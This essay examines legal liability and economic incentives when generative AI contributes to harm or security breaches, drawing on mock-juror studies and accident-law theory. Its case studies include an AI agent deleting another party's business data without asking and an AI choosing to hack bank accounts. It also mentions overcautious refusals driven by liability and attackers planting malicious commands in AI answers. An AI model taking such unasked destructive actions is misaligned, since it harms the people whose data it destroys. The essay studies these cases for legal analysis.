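In American negligence cases, a jury usually sets the percentages of fault that determine who pays. There is no known verdict on a security breach that followed an AI's recommendation, so the best evidence comes from mock jurors. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that asked 199 Americans to divide fault in lawsuits over harm involving generative AI. The experiment examined what happens when jurors blame the AI system itself, which is not a legal person and cannot pay.

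### Four cases and three phases

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. They first learned a simplified legal test, in which conduct counted as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

Each participant then judged two of four short written cases. In every case, a victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI system and the company that developed and ran it. The researchers call this company the "deployer", but unlike the "deployer" in most American statutes, it was both the model provider and the tool integrator.

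Two of the cases are fairly close to a security breach:

- **Data loss.** The owner of an electronics store shared a web server with a neighbour who ran a restaurant. The store owner managed the server but did not label the files, and he ignored two emails recommending a free backup feature. The neighbour gave the password to an AI system and asked it to fix his slow website. It found the server full, assumed that old order data was irrelevant, and deleted it without asking. Most of that data belonged to the store.
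- **Leaked manuscript.** An author emailed his unpublished novel to a few friends as an ordinary PDF, forgetting his publisher's advice to consider view-only links. One friend, an editor, uploaded it to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained its AI on users' uploads unless they opted out, and strangers later extracted long passages from the system and posted them online. The publisher cancelled the book deal.

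In the third case, a scammer used a fan's cloned recording of an influencer's voice to fake her kidnapping. In the fourth, a man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's suggestion to fast, and ended up in hospital.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and in the second phase they divided the 100% among the other three. In the third phase, they learned the rules for converting fault into damages and repeated the task with an on-screen calculator that showed what each defendant might owe.

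### Who blamed the AI system

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system in at least one of them. Participants did so in about 40% of answers on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but in only 16% on the fake kidnapping and 10% on the diet plan. The researchers wrote the last two cases so that the company's product did not clearly cause the harm.

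Participants gave quite different reasons for how they divided fault. One assigned 65% of the fault for the data loss to the AI system because it had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave the AI system 35% in the same case but noted that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The second participant's reasoning is much closer to the law, and a claimant's lawyer would want jurors to think that way. Jurors may still believe that an AI acted autonomously, even though California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI did so.

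Participants who believed more strongly that everyday AI systems could plan, control themselves or feel pain assigned at most slightly more fault to the AI system. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Americans read articles about AI in either human-like or neutral language. The wording made little or no difference to how they ranked the responsibility of users, companies and AI systems. So a company probably gains little in court by describing its product as if it were a person.

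### Where the blame went

The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user instead of to the company. They measure it in two ways and illustrate the difference with three participants who each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI system.

The table shows how each of them reassigned the 15%. The last two columns apply comparative fault and several liability to the $100,000 loss.

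| What the participant did | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | Author collects if both can pay | Author collects if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole 15% to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Increased all three shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Moved fault to the author and the editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

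The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over the AI system's entire share, and by that standard the second and third participants both leaked blame. The proportional measure assumes that the remaining shares should grow in proportion to their size, which is how courts commonly reallocate a share when one party cannot pay. Only the third participant leaked blame on this measure. Both measures leave out very small changes.

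Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 usable answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). (Two answers dropped out because they had put all the fault on the AI system, which left nothing to scale up.)

The 73% depends on a view about who should answer for an AI system. Nguyen and colleagues defend that view, without fully committing to it, by comparing the company to an employer, which is liable for its employees' whole share of the fault, and to a manufacturer under strict product liability. A juror who thought the editor's upload partly explained the AI's behaviour could reasonably give him some of the 15%. The 27% is better evidence that people actively turned against the victim or the user, because jurors could scale the shares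 proportionally without changing their minds about the three parties.

Both percentages also exclude participants who never blamed the AI system. Among all 389 usable answers, leakage occurred in about 18% by the absolute measure and 7% by the proportional one. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, and some participants may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered the case.

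However, even proportional scaling could badly hurt the bookkeeper who pasted a malicious command, because she is both the victim and the user. Suppose a juror puts 45% of the fault on her, 40% on the AI company and 15% on the assistant. If the company takes on the assistant's 15%, she recovers $55,000 of her $100,000. If the juror instead divides that 15% between her and the company in proportion to their shares, her share rises to about 53%, and in most states she would recover nothing.

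### Jurors who know what their verdict will cost

Some rules have a threshold at which a small change in fault greatly changes the award. A juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing might assign the victim 49% out of sympathy. To test this, the researchers taught a third of the participants only comparative fault and several liability, which have no threshold. The others each learned one rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a bar on victims with at least half the fault, full joint and several liability, or joint and several liability only for defendants with at least 51% of the fault.

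The rules barely changed the findings of fault. None of the four had a statistically reliable effect by itself, but together they made a finding on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who knew about a threshold crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, once to the victim's disadvantage. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds.

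The few participants who moved a share across the 50% mark never mentioned money. One reduced the store owner's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the file would be safe, although the case included no such detail.

This is reassuring, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the 51% rule, the results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 15 points. Many participants also began too far from a threshold to be tempted to move their answer across it. In the test of contributory negligence, only 23% of answers started in the range the researchers considered suitable. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, who found that juries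 were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would defeat the claim. Those juries were deciding about real money, though the study could not prove that the rule caused the difference.

### The case for joint and several liability

The researchers propose a narrow exception for states that normally use several liability. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together caused an indivisible harm, they would be jointly and severally liable.

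Their first argument is that blame often shifts to the user, who usually has less money than the company. In the last row of the table, the exception would let the author collect $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000. Their second is that jurors seem unlikely to blame an innocent company just to get the victim paid. They also point to Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but make exceptions for certain kinds of pollution. They accept that the exception could slow down small AI companies, but think stronger safety incentives would justify this.

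The first argument only partly supports the proposal. Joint and several liability protects victims from a user who can't pay, whether or not any blame shifted to that user. It also doesn't correct for blame that shifts to the victim, as the researchers acknowledge. Even with the exception, the author in the last row loses $15,000 because his own share rose from 10% to 25%.

Telling jurors to treat the AI system's conduct as the company's own would address both kinds of leakage more directly. But this could be unfair to the company if the user had given the AI misleading instructions or switched off its safeguards, so jurors would have to remain free to blame the user for that.

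In the bookkeeper's case, the proposal would mainly help her clients. If she had no money, they could collect the full award for their stolen tax records from the AI company, provided they proved that it owed them a duty and had been careless. She would still bear whatever share of her own loss a jury assigned to her.

### How far this applies to a security breach

None of the four cases involves a user who suffers a breach by following an AI's advice. Only the diet case is about advice, and the AI's plan in that case was medically safe and carried a warning that the man ignored. After the AI system was removed from the list, participants assigned him an average of 64% of the fault. That result is weak evidence of how they would judge a user whose assistant recommended malware without any warning.

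Participants read one paragraph per case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and must argue with each other. Participants also needed a degree, which makes the group unlike most juries. Juries in some states can assign fault to a criminal, but participants could not, even in the kidnapping case.

The experiment also did not separate the model provider from the tool integrator. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the two companies can divide responsibility by contract. This is fair for large companies, but less so for a small integrator that cannot negotiate.

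*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to this question, with five experiments on British and American participants. The researchers told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts, then asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less.

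When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the banks, the AI's average rating was 74 and the user's was 50. Another version split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an agentic tool that carried it out. The tool received 79 and the model 70, while the user's rating fell to 28. If jurors think similarly, the integrator would bear somewhat more blame than the model provider when an agent acts by itself. A user might also benefit from explaining to the jury how many components were involved.

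Mock jurors also rated the user less at fault when the scenario included a developer that had skipped its security tests, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. So a claimant who used the AI has a good reason to show exactly which precaution the company skipped, rather than just describe what the AI did wrong.

In a reversed version, the AI told a person to hack the banks and the person obeyed. Participants gave the person about 87 and the AI 57. This version most resembles following a recommendation, but the person knowingly committed a crime, so it is a poor guide to how jurors would treat someone the AI had misled.

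Two studies of people who follow honest advice are more encouraging for users. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver who crashed while using an AI assistant that only gave warnings or guidance. On a 200-point scale, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant was working than when it was off, but still more responsible than the AI. A similar device without AI had no reliable effect. In a lawsuit, however, the assistant cannot bear its share of the responsibility, so some of it could return to the driver.

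In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants rated following its advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI had recommended unusual care, they judged following and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable.

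This could somewhat reassure an administrator who applied a conventional-looking setting on an AI's advice. The comparison with doctors is less useful for the bookkeeper, because she could not assess the recommendation as a doctor can.

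## What each way of splitting the loss encourages

Economists ask how a rule for dividing losses will change what people do next, while jurors look back at what people did. The bookkeeper has more reason to check a command before running it if she expects to bear any loss, and the maker of her AI assistant has more reason to build a malware check if it expects to pay.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi did much of the early work on this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) summarise his view that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, as well as do justice. That total includes the harm, both sides' precautions, insurance and the legal system, so a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is wasteful. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, cite Calabresi for the principle that liability should fall on the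 "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. They worry that a novice who uses AI-written code could be liable for security flaws she had no reasonable way to detect.

Negligence law uses a similar calculation. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss.

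Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, warns that the idea of the cheapest cost avoider can be misleading. It fits cases where either party alone could remove the whole risk. If an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can prevent it by spending 20, only the injurer should act. In most accidents, each side can remove only part of the risk, and both should often take precautions. Security breaches are usually like this, because a scanner misses some malicious commands and a careful user misses others.

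### A worked example

Suppose a breach costs a user $20,000 and has a 1% chance each year, for an expected loss of $200 a year. A model provider that also makes the tool can run a check that costs $20 per user and halves the chance of a breach. Users can halve it again by checking recommendations themselves, which takes time worth $60 a year to a novice and $30 to an expert. These numbers are invented, but the structure follows Shavell's model of accidents in which both sides can take care.

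| Who checks | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost, novice | Total cost, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| User only | 0.5% | $100 | $160 | $130 |
| Provider only | 0.5% | $100 | $120 | $120 |
| Both | 0.25% | $50 | $130 | $100 |

If the user is a novice, it is cheapest for only the provider to check. After the provider's check, a novice would spend $60 to avoid a further $50 of expected loss. An expert would spend only $30 to avoid that $50, so both the expert and the provider should check.

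The next table shows what happens if each party takes a precaution only when it saves that party money.

| Who bears the loss | Who checks | Total cost, novice | Total cost, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| User bears all of it | User | $160 | $130 |
| Provider bears all of it | Provider | $120 | $120 |
| Each bears half | Provider | $120 | $120 |
| Provider pays only if it skipped its check | Provider, and also the expert | $120 | $100 |

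If users bear the whole loss, the provider gains nothing from its check, unless it worries about its reputation or losing customers. Shavell points out that liability would be unnecessary if customers knew the risks exactly. In this example, the provider's check would be worth $60 a year to a well-informed novice and $50 to an expert, and both would pay $20 more for a tool that had it. But few users can tell which assistants check their commands. People who underestimate a risk also tend to accept contract terms that disclaim liability for it, which is a reason for courts to be sceptical of the liability caps in AI companies' standard terms.

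An even split does not get the expert to check. After the provider's check, the expert's own check prevents $50 of expected loss, but half of that benefit goes to the provider, so the expert would spend $30 to save $25. No other fixed split would reliably get both to check, because the expert has to bear more than 60% of the loss for checking to save money, and the provider has to bear more than 40% if the expert is already checking. With 70% of the loss on the expert, the provider would drop its check and the total cost would rise to $130.

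The fourth rule, ordinary negligence, achieves the lowest cost for both kinds of user. The provider checks to avoid liability. The user then bears any remaining loss, so the expert has good reason to check too. Shavell shows that comparative fault has the same effect if courts set the right standard of care for each side. In that theory, the percentages of fault that juries assign matter only when both sides were careless.

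However, the standard has to suit the user. Suppose the provider must pay for a breach only when the user checked the suggestion. A novice would then spend $60 on checking to keep her right to compensation, and the total cost would be $130 instead of $120. This supports expecting less from the bookkeeper than from a professional developer.

A negligence rule costs little in this example partly because careful providers pay no compensation. A novice who suffers a breach despite the provider's check bears the full $20,000 loss. Many people would find that unfair, but Shavell leaves fairness out of his calculations for convenience.

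The example also leaves out third parties such as the bookkeeper's clients, who could have done almost nothing to protect their tax records. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* recommends keeping the negligence rule for harm to people who deal with the injurer voluntarily and, for harm to outsiders, comparing how far each side's conduct caused the loss. Under that approach, the clients could recover even from a company that had taken reasonable care.

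### Companies that cannot pay and victims who cannot prove their case

The results change if the party that should run the check has little money. Suppose the law makes a small tool integrator bear every loss, but it can pay each victim only $2,000. It expects to pay $20 a year per user without the check and $10 with it. Running the check would cost it $20 to save $10, so it skips the check. Users who realise this will protect themselves, and the total cost goes back up to $160 for a novice and $130 for an expert.

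A limit of $2,000 is plausible. If one malicious add-on compromised 500 customers in a week, a company worth $1 million would have $2,000 for each of them.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) lists remedies for this "judgment-proof problem", including minimum assets, safety regulation, criminal penalties and liability for another party that has some control, which here could be the model provider. If the provider had to pay the $18,000 that the integrator could not, a $20 check would save it $90 a year per user, and it could make the check a condition of using its model. This argument for joint and several liability does not depend on the blame shifting that Nguyen and colleagues measured. However, a cautious provider might refuse to supply small integrators.

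Weak evidence has the same effect as a lack of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it can be hard to trace harm to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish in full how they manage risk. If only one victim in ten could prove a claim, even a rich provider would expect a check that costs $20 to save it only $10. Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages by ten in such cases. American courts generally reserve extra damages for conduct worse than carelessness, so better records are probably more realistic.

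Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system costs a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. If the provider bears every loss in the example, victims receive an average of $100 a year per user, and equal legal costs would raise the total from $120 to $220, which is more than the $200 cost when nobody checks. Making the provider pay would be cheaper than leaving the loss with novices only if claims cost less than 40 cents per dollar that victims receive. A simple refund scheme for confirmed malware might cost that little, but contested product liability suits would not.

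A negligence rule seems likely to produce fewer claims because careful companies owe nothing, but each claim costs more when the parties dispute what care the company took. Schäfer and Schönenberger expect strict liability to produce more claims, with a smaller share going to trial because both sides can predict the result more easily.

### How often people check AI answers

All of these rules assume that users who risk a loss will check the AI's suggestions. People say they check fairly often. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), survey participants reported always verifying chatbot output when it involved facts (68.0%), numbers (51.6%) or work (47.7%). In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported double-checking moderately, and 38.9% said a high-stakes subject prompted them to. On average, they were neutral on whether they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

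Observed behaviour is less reassuring. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded whether people looked at the sources beside an AI's answers. Even ChatGPT's users, who looked most often, moved the cursor over a reference only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, yet they were highly satisfied with the answers.

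Attackers can also anticipate which answers people tend to check. People interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) verified answers that seemed wrong or unclear, or that mattered for work or study, and often skipped simple facts. An airline's phone number looks like a simple fact, and a planted command comes with a reassuring explanation, so people may not check either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who already trusted chatbots checked less. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more, but it helped them get the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

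Product design can lead users to check an AI's answers more often when they are wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing users how uncertain the AI was. With one of them, participants searched the web in about 16% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong. Without any such display, the two rates did not differ significantly.

These studies are about questions and sources rather than commands and packages, so they are only a rough guide to security breaches. If novices checked commands as rarely as ChatGPT's users clicked on references, their checks would reduce the remaining $100 of expected loss in the example to $94, not $50. An integrator can see from its own data how rarely users check, so it could hardly claim that it expected them to catch what its product missed.

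This evidence does not settle how much of the loss a court should assign to the user. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they can find common behavior careless, as it was among tugboat owners. But assigning users a large share will probably do little to prevent breaches. Few novices know about comparative fault, and someone who does not check an AI's suggestion when her own savings are at risk is unlikely to start because a court might reduce her compensation. Companies have legal departments that track these rules closely, so liability should influence them more than individuals.

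### A model of people who supervise AI

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, analyses the same conflict mathematically. In its model, a user chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as using an AI-designed component in a building. The risky option brings a benefit V, but with probability q it also causes harm H to other people and damages the user's reputation by d.

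An AI recommends one of the options. Its recommendation is reliable with probability p and otherwise random, in which case it is right half the time. The developer can pay to raise p above a publicly known baseline, but the user cannot see whether it has. The user can pay k to check the recommendation, and if it is unreliable, the check reveals this with probability m.

If the user is liable, the user makes the best decisions about when to check and when to act. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because customers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest in reliability, but users make worse decisions. They mostly check too little, because the developer will pay for a breach. Sometimes they check too much or avoid the AI altogether, because the developer's money can't repair their reputation.

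Which effect matters more depends on how good the technology already is. In De Chiara and colleagues' numerical example (V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2), a liable user checks when the AI's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range the user ignores the AI, and above it the user trusts it without checking. Their formulas imply that user liability gives the better overall result until baseline reliability reaches about 65%, when the AI recommends correctly about 83% of the time. Beyond that point, developer liability is better. The exact figures mean little, but they illustrate the general finding that the best rule can change as AI improves.

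Developer liability is always better for what the paper calls low-risk activities, those worth doing on average even without advice (q is no greater than V/(H + d)). Users follow a favourable recommendation for these activities without checking it, whoever is liable, so making users liable achieves nothing. Many everyday commands are probably low-risk. If a command saves $50 of work and has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is only $10.

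De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays only if the user checked. It leads to too much checking, like the rule that denied compensation to novices who did not check. It also requires users to prove that they checked, which would be hard for someone who read a command, saw nothing wrong and ran it.

When a breach harms only the user, having no liability rule is the same as making the user liable, because she bears the whole loss either way. The bookkeeper already has every reason to protect her own savings, so the economic case for making the developer pay her is that it would improve the assistant. Sharing the loss gives both of them some reason to prevent breaches, but the larger the user's share, the less the developer invests in improving the assistant.

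The model has important limits because it assumes that there is only one developer, both sides can always pay in full, and users understand the risk perfectly. It also leaves out attackers, and real criminals study which answers people trust, so better average reliability may not make planted commands safer to run without checking.

### Unwanted effects of liability

Making companies pay can also cause harm, though most of the predictions below come from theory or older industries rather than from AI tools.

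**Refusals and warnings.** Companies may take too many precautions if they can't predict what a court will consider careful. In one of Shavell's examples, moderate care costs 3 and high care costs 5. High care reduces the expected loss only from 10 to 9, so it isn't worth the extra 2. But if courts mistake moderate care for no care a third of the time, a company that takes moderate care expects to pay 6.3 in total. High care brings that down to 5.45, so the company chooses it. For an AI assistant, high care might mean refusing to give any Terminal command. The user may then look for a command on an unfamiliar forum, and nobody would sue the assistant's maker over that.

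There is some evidence of the same behaviour in medicine. Kessler and McClellan (1996), whom Shavell cites, found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in American states that had limited malpractice liability, without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Warnings are an even easier defence than extra tests because they cost a company almost nothing, but each unnecessary warning makes users less likely to read the next.

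Mukherjee and Chang suggest reducing liability for companies that follow best practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. That would make the standard more predictable. However, Shavell's theory suggests that companies would then neglect any precaution the standard leaves out, and attackers would look for those gaps.

**Careless users.** People who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful. This worry seems exaggerated for individuals, since no payment makes up for weeks of replacing passwords and arguing with banks. It is more serious for businesses, which could save money by reviewing AI output less if the developer had to pay for the resulting mistakes. Reducing a business's compensation to reflect its own fault would limit this, and courts can more reasonably expect businesses than individuals to know the rule.

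A provider that bears every loss may withdraw its tool. In the worked example, it would spend $120 a year on each user, compared with $20 under negligence. It could not afford to keep offering the tool for free unless each user was worth at least $120 a year to it. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many American manufacturers left their markets because of the cost of product liability insurance.

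Withdrawing some features would be good, though. Suppose a feature that lets an agent install packages unattended is worth $90 a year to a user, but needs the $20 check and still leaves $100 of expected loss. It does more harm than good. Under negligence, a provider could still sell it profitably to people who did not understand the risk. Under strict liability, the provider would have to charge at least $120, and nobody would buy it. The provider could remove that feature and keep the free chatbot.

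**Less testing and logging.** Shavell points out that a company that investigates a risk can create evidence that it could have prevented the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes treating developers as knowing about any risk that their own logs or assessments identified, which would make this problem worse. The rule is fair to a victim whose loss the company had predicted, but a company could avoid it by not looking for risks. English courts partly counter this incentive by being willing to draw inferences from missing records, and logs can help a company prove that a user ignored a specific warning. Still, requiring companies to keep certain records would be more reliable than trusting them to keep evidence that could be used against them.

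### Who could have prevented each breach most cheaply

No source gives the cost of every possible precaution in the five kinds of incident, so the following table is a matter of judgement.

| Incident | Cheap precaution | Party best placed to take it | Pressure from current liability law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package names | List the names a model invents and warn about new packages | Model provider and tool integrator | Weak, because most losses are purely financial |
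| Malicious add-ons | Limit copied uploads and block reported files | Marketplace | Weak if the project has no money |
| Shared chatbot pages | Label display names as unverified and check who is advertising | AI company and search engine | Weak in the US, stronger in the EU after a report |
| False help lines | Compare the number with the business's own website | Search engine | Unsettled |
| Bad advice at work | Require a second person to approve access changes | Employer | Strong |

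AI companies can guard against **invented package names** far more cheaply than users can, because one precaution protects every user. If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, looking up a package for one minute costs $1. For a tool with 100,000 users who each install one unfamiliar package a week, those checks would cost $5.2 million a year. Churilov estimates that searching for a model's invented names costs $1,160, so repeating the search every month would cost the provider about $14,000 a year. Professionals should still check unfamiliar packages themselves.

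For **malicious add-ons**, a simple upload limit would have cost the marketplace far less than it would cost every user to vet every skill. But the marketplace may be unable to pay even though it is the cheapest cost avoider, as in the $2,000 example. Liability would have more effect on businesses that sell OpenClaw as a service, which could refuse to offer unscreened skills. The model provider is a poor substitute because it doesn't control what the marketplace publishes.

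With **shared chatbot pages**, several companies could easily have taken precautions, but Section 230 removes much of the legal pressure on two of them. One of the most useful precautions was a warning about pasted commands from Apple, which victims would be unlikely to sue. The warning can protect people from a malicious page on any website, including ones that AI companies and Google have never seen. Liability might not have produced it, because the company that can most easily prevent the harm may have no duty to the victim.

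Users can protect themselves most easily against false help lines, because anyone can find a large airline's number on its own website in a minute. However, a caller has little reason to suspect the number Google shows, and Google could protect everyone who asks by checking it against the website only occasionally. Google therefore seems better placed to bear the loss for well-known businesses. For businesses without a reliable website, making Google pay might only lead it to stop showing their numbers.

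**Bad advice at work** is the clearest case for leaving most of the loss with the business that used the AI. An employer like Meta knows which changes could expose data and can require a second approval, which would catch a colleague's mistakes as well as an AI's. An outside supplier wouldn't know the employer's systems or staff, but it could stop its agent from posting answers without permission. A contract that caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees gives it little reason to do so.
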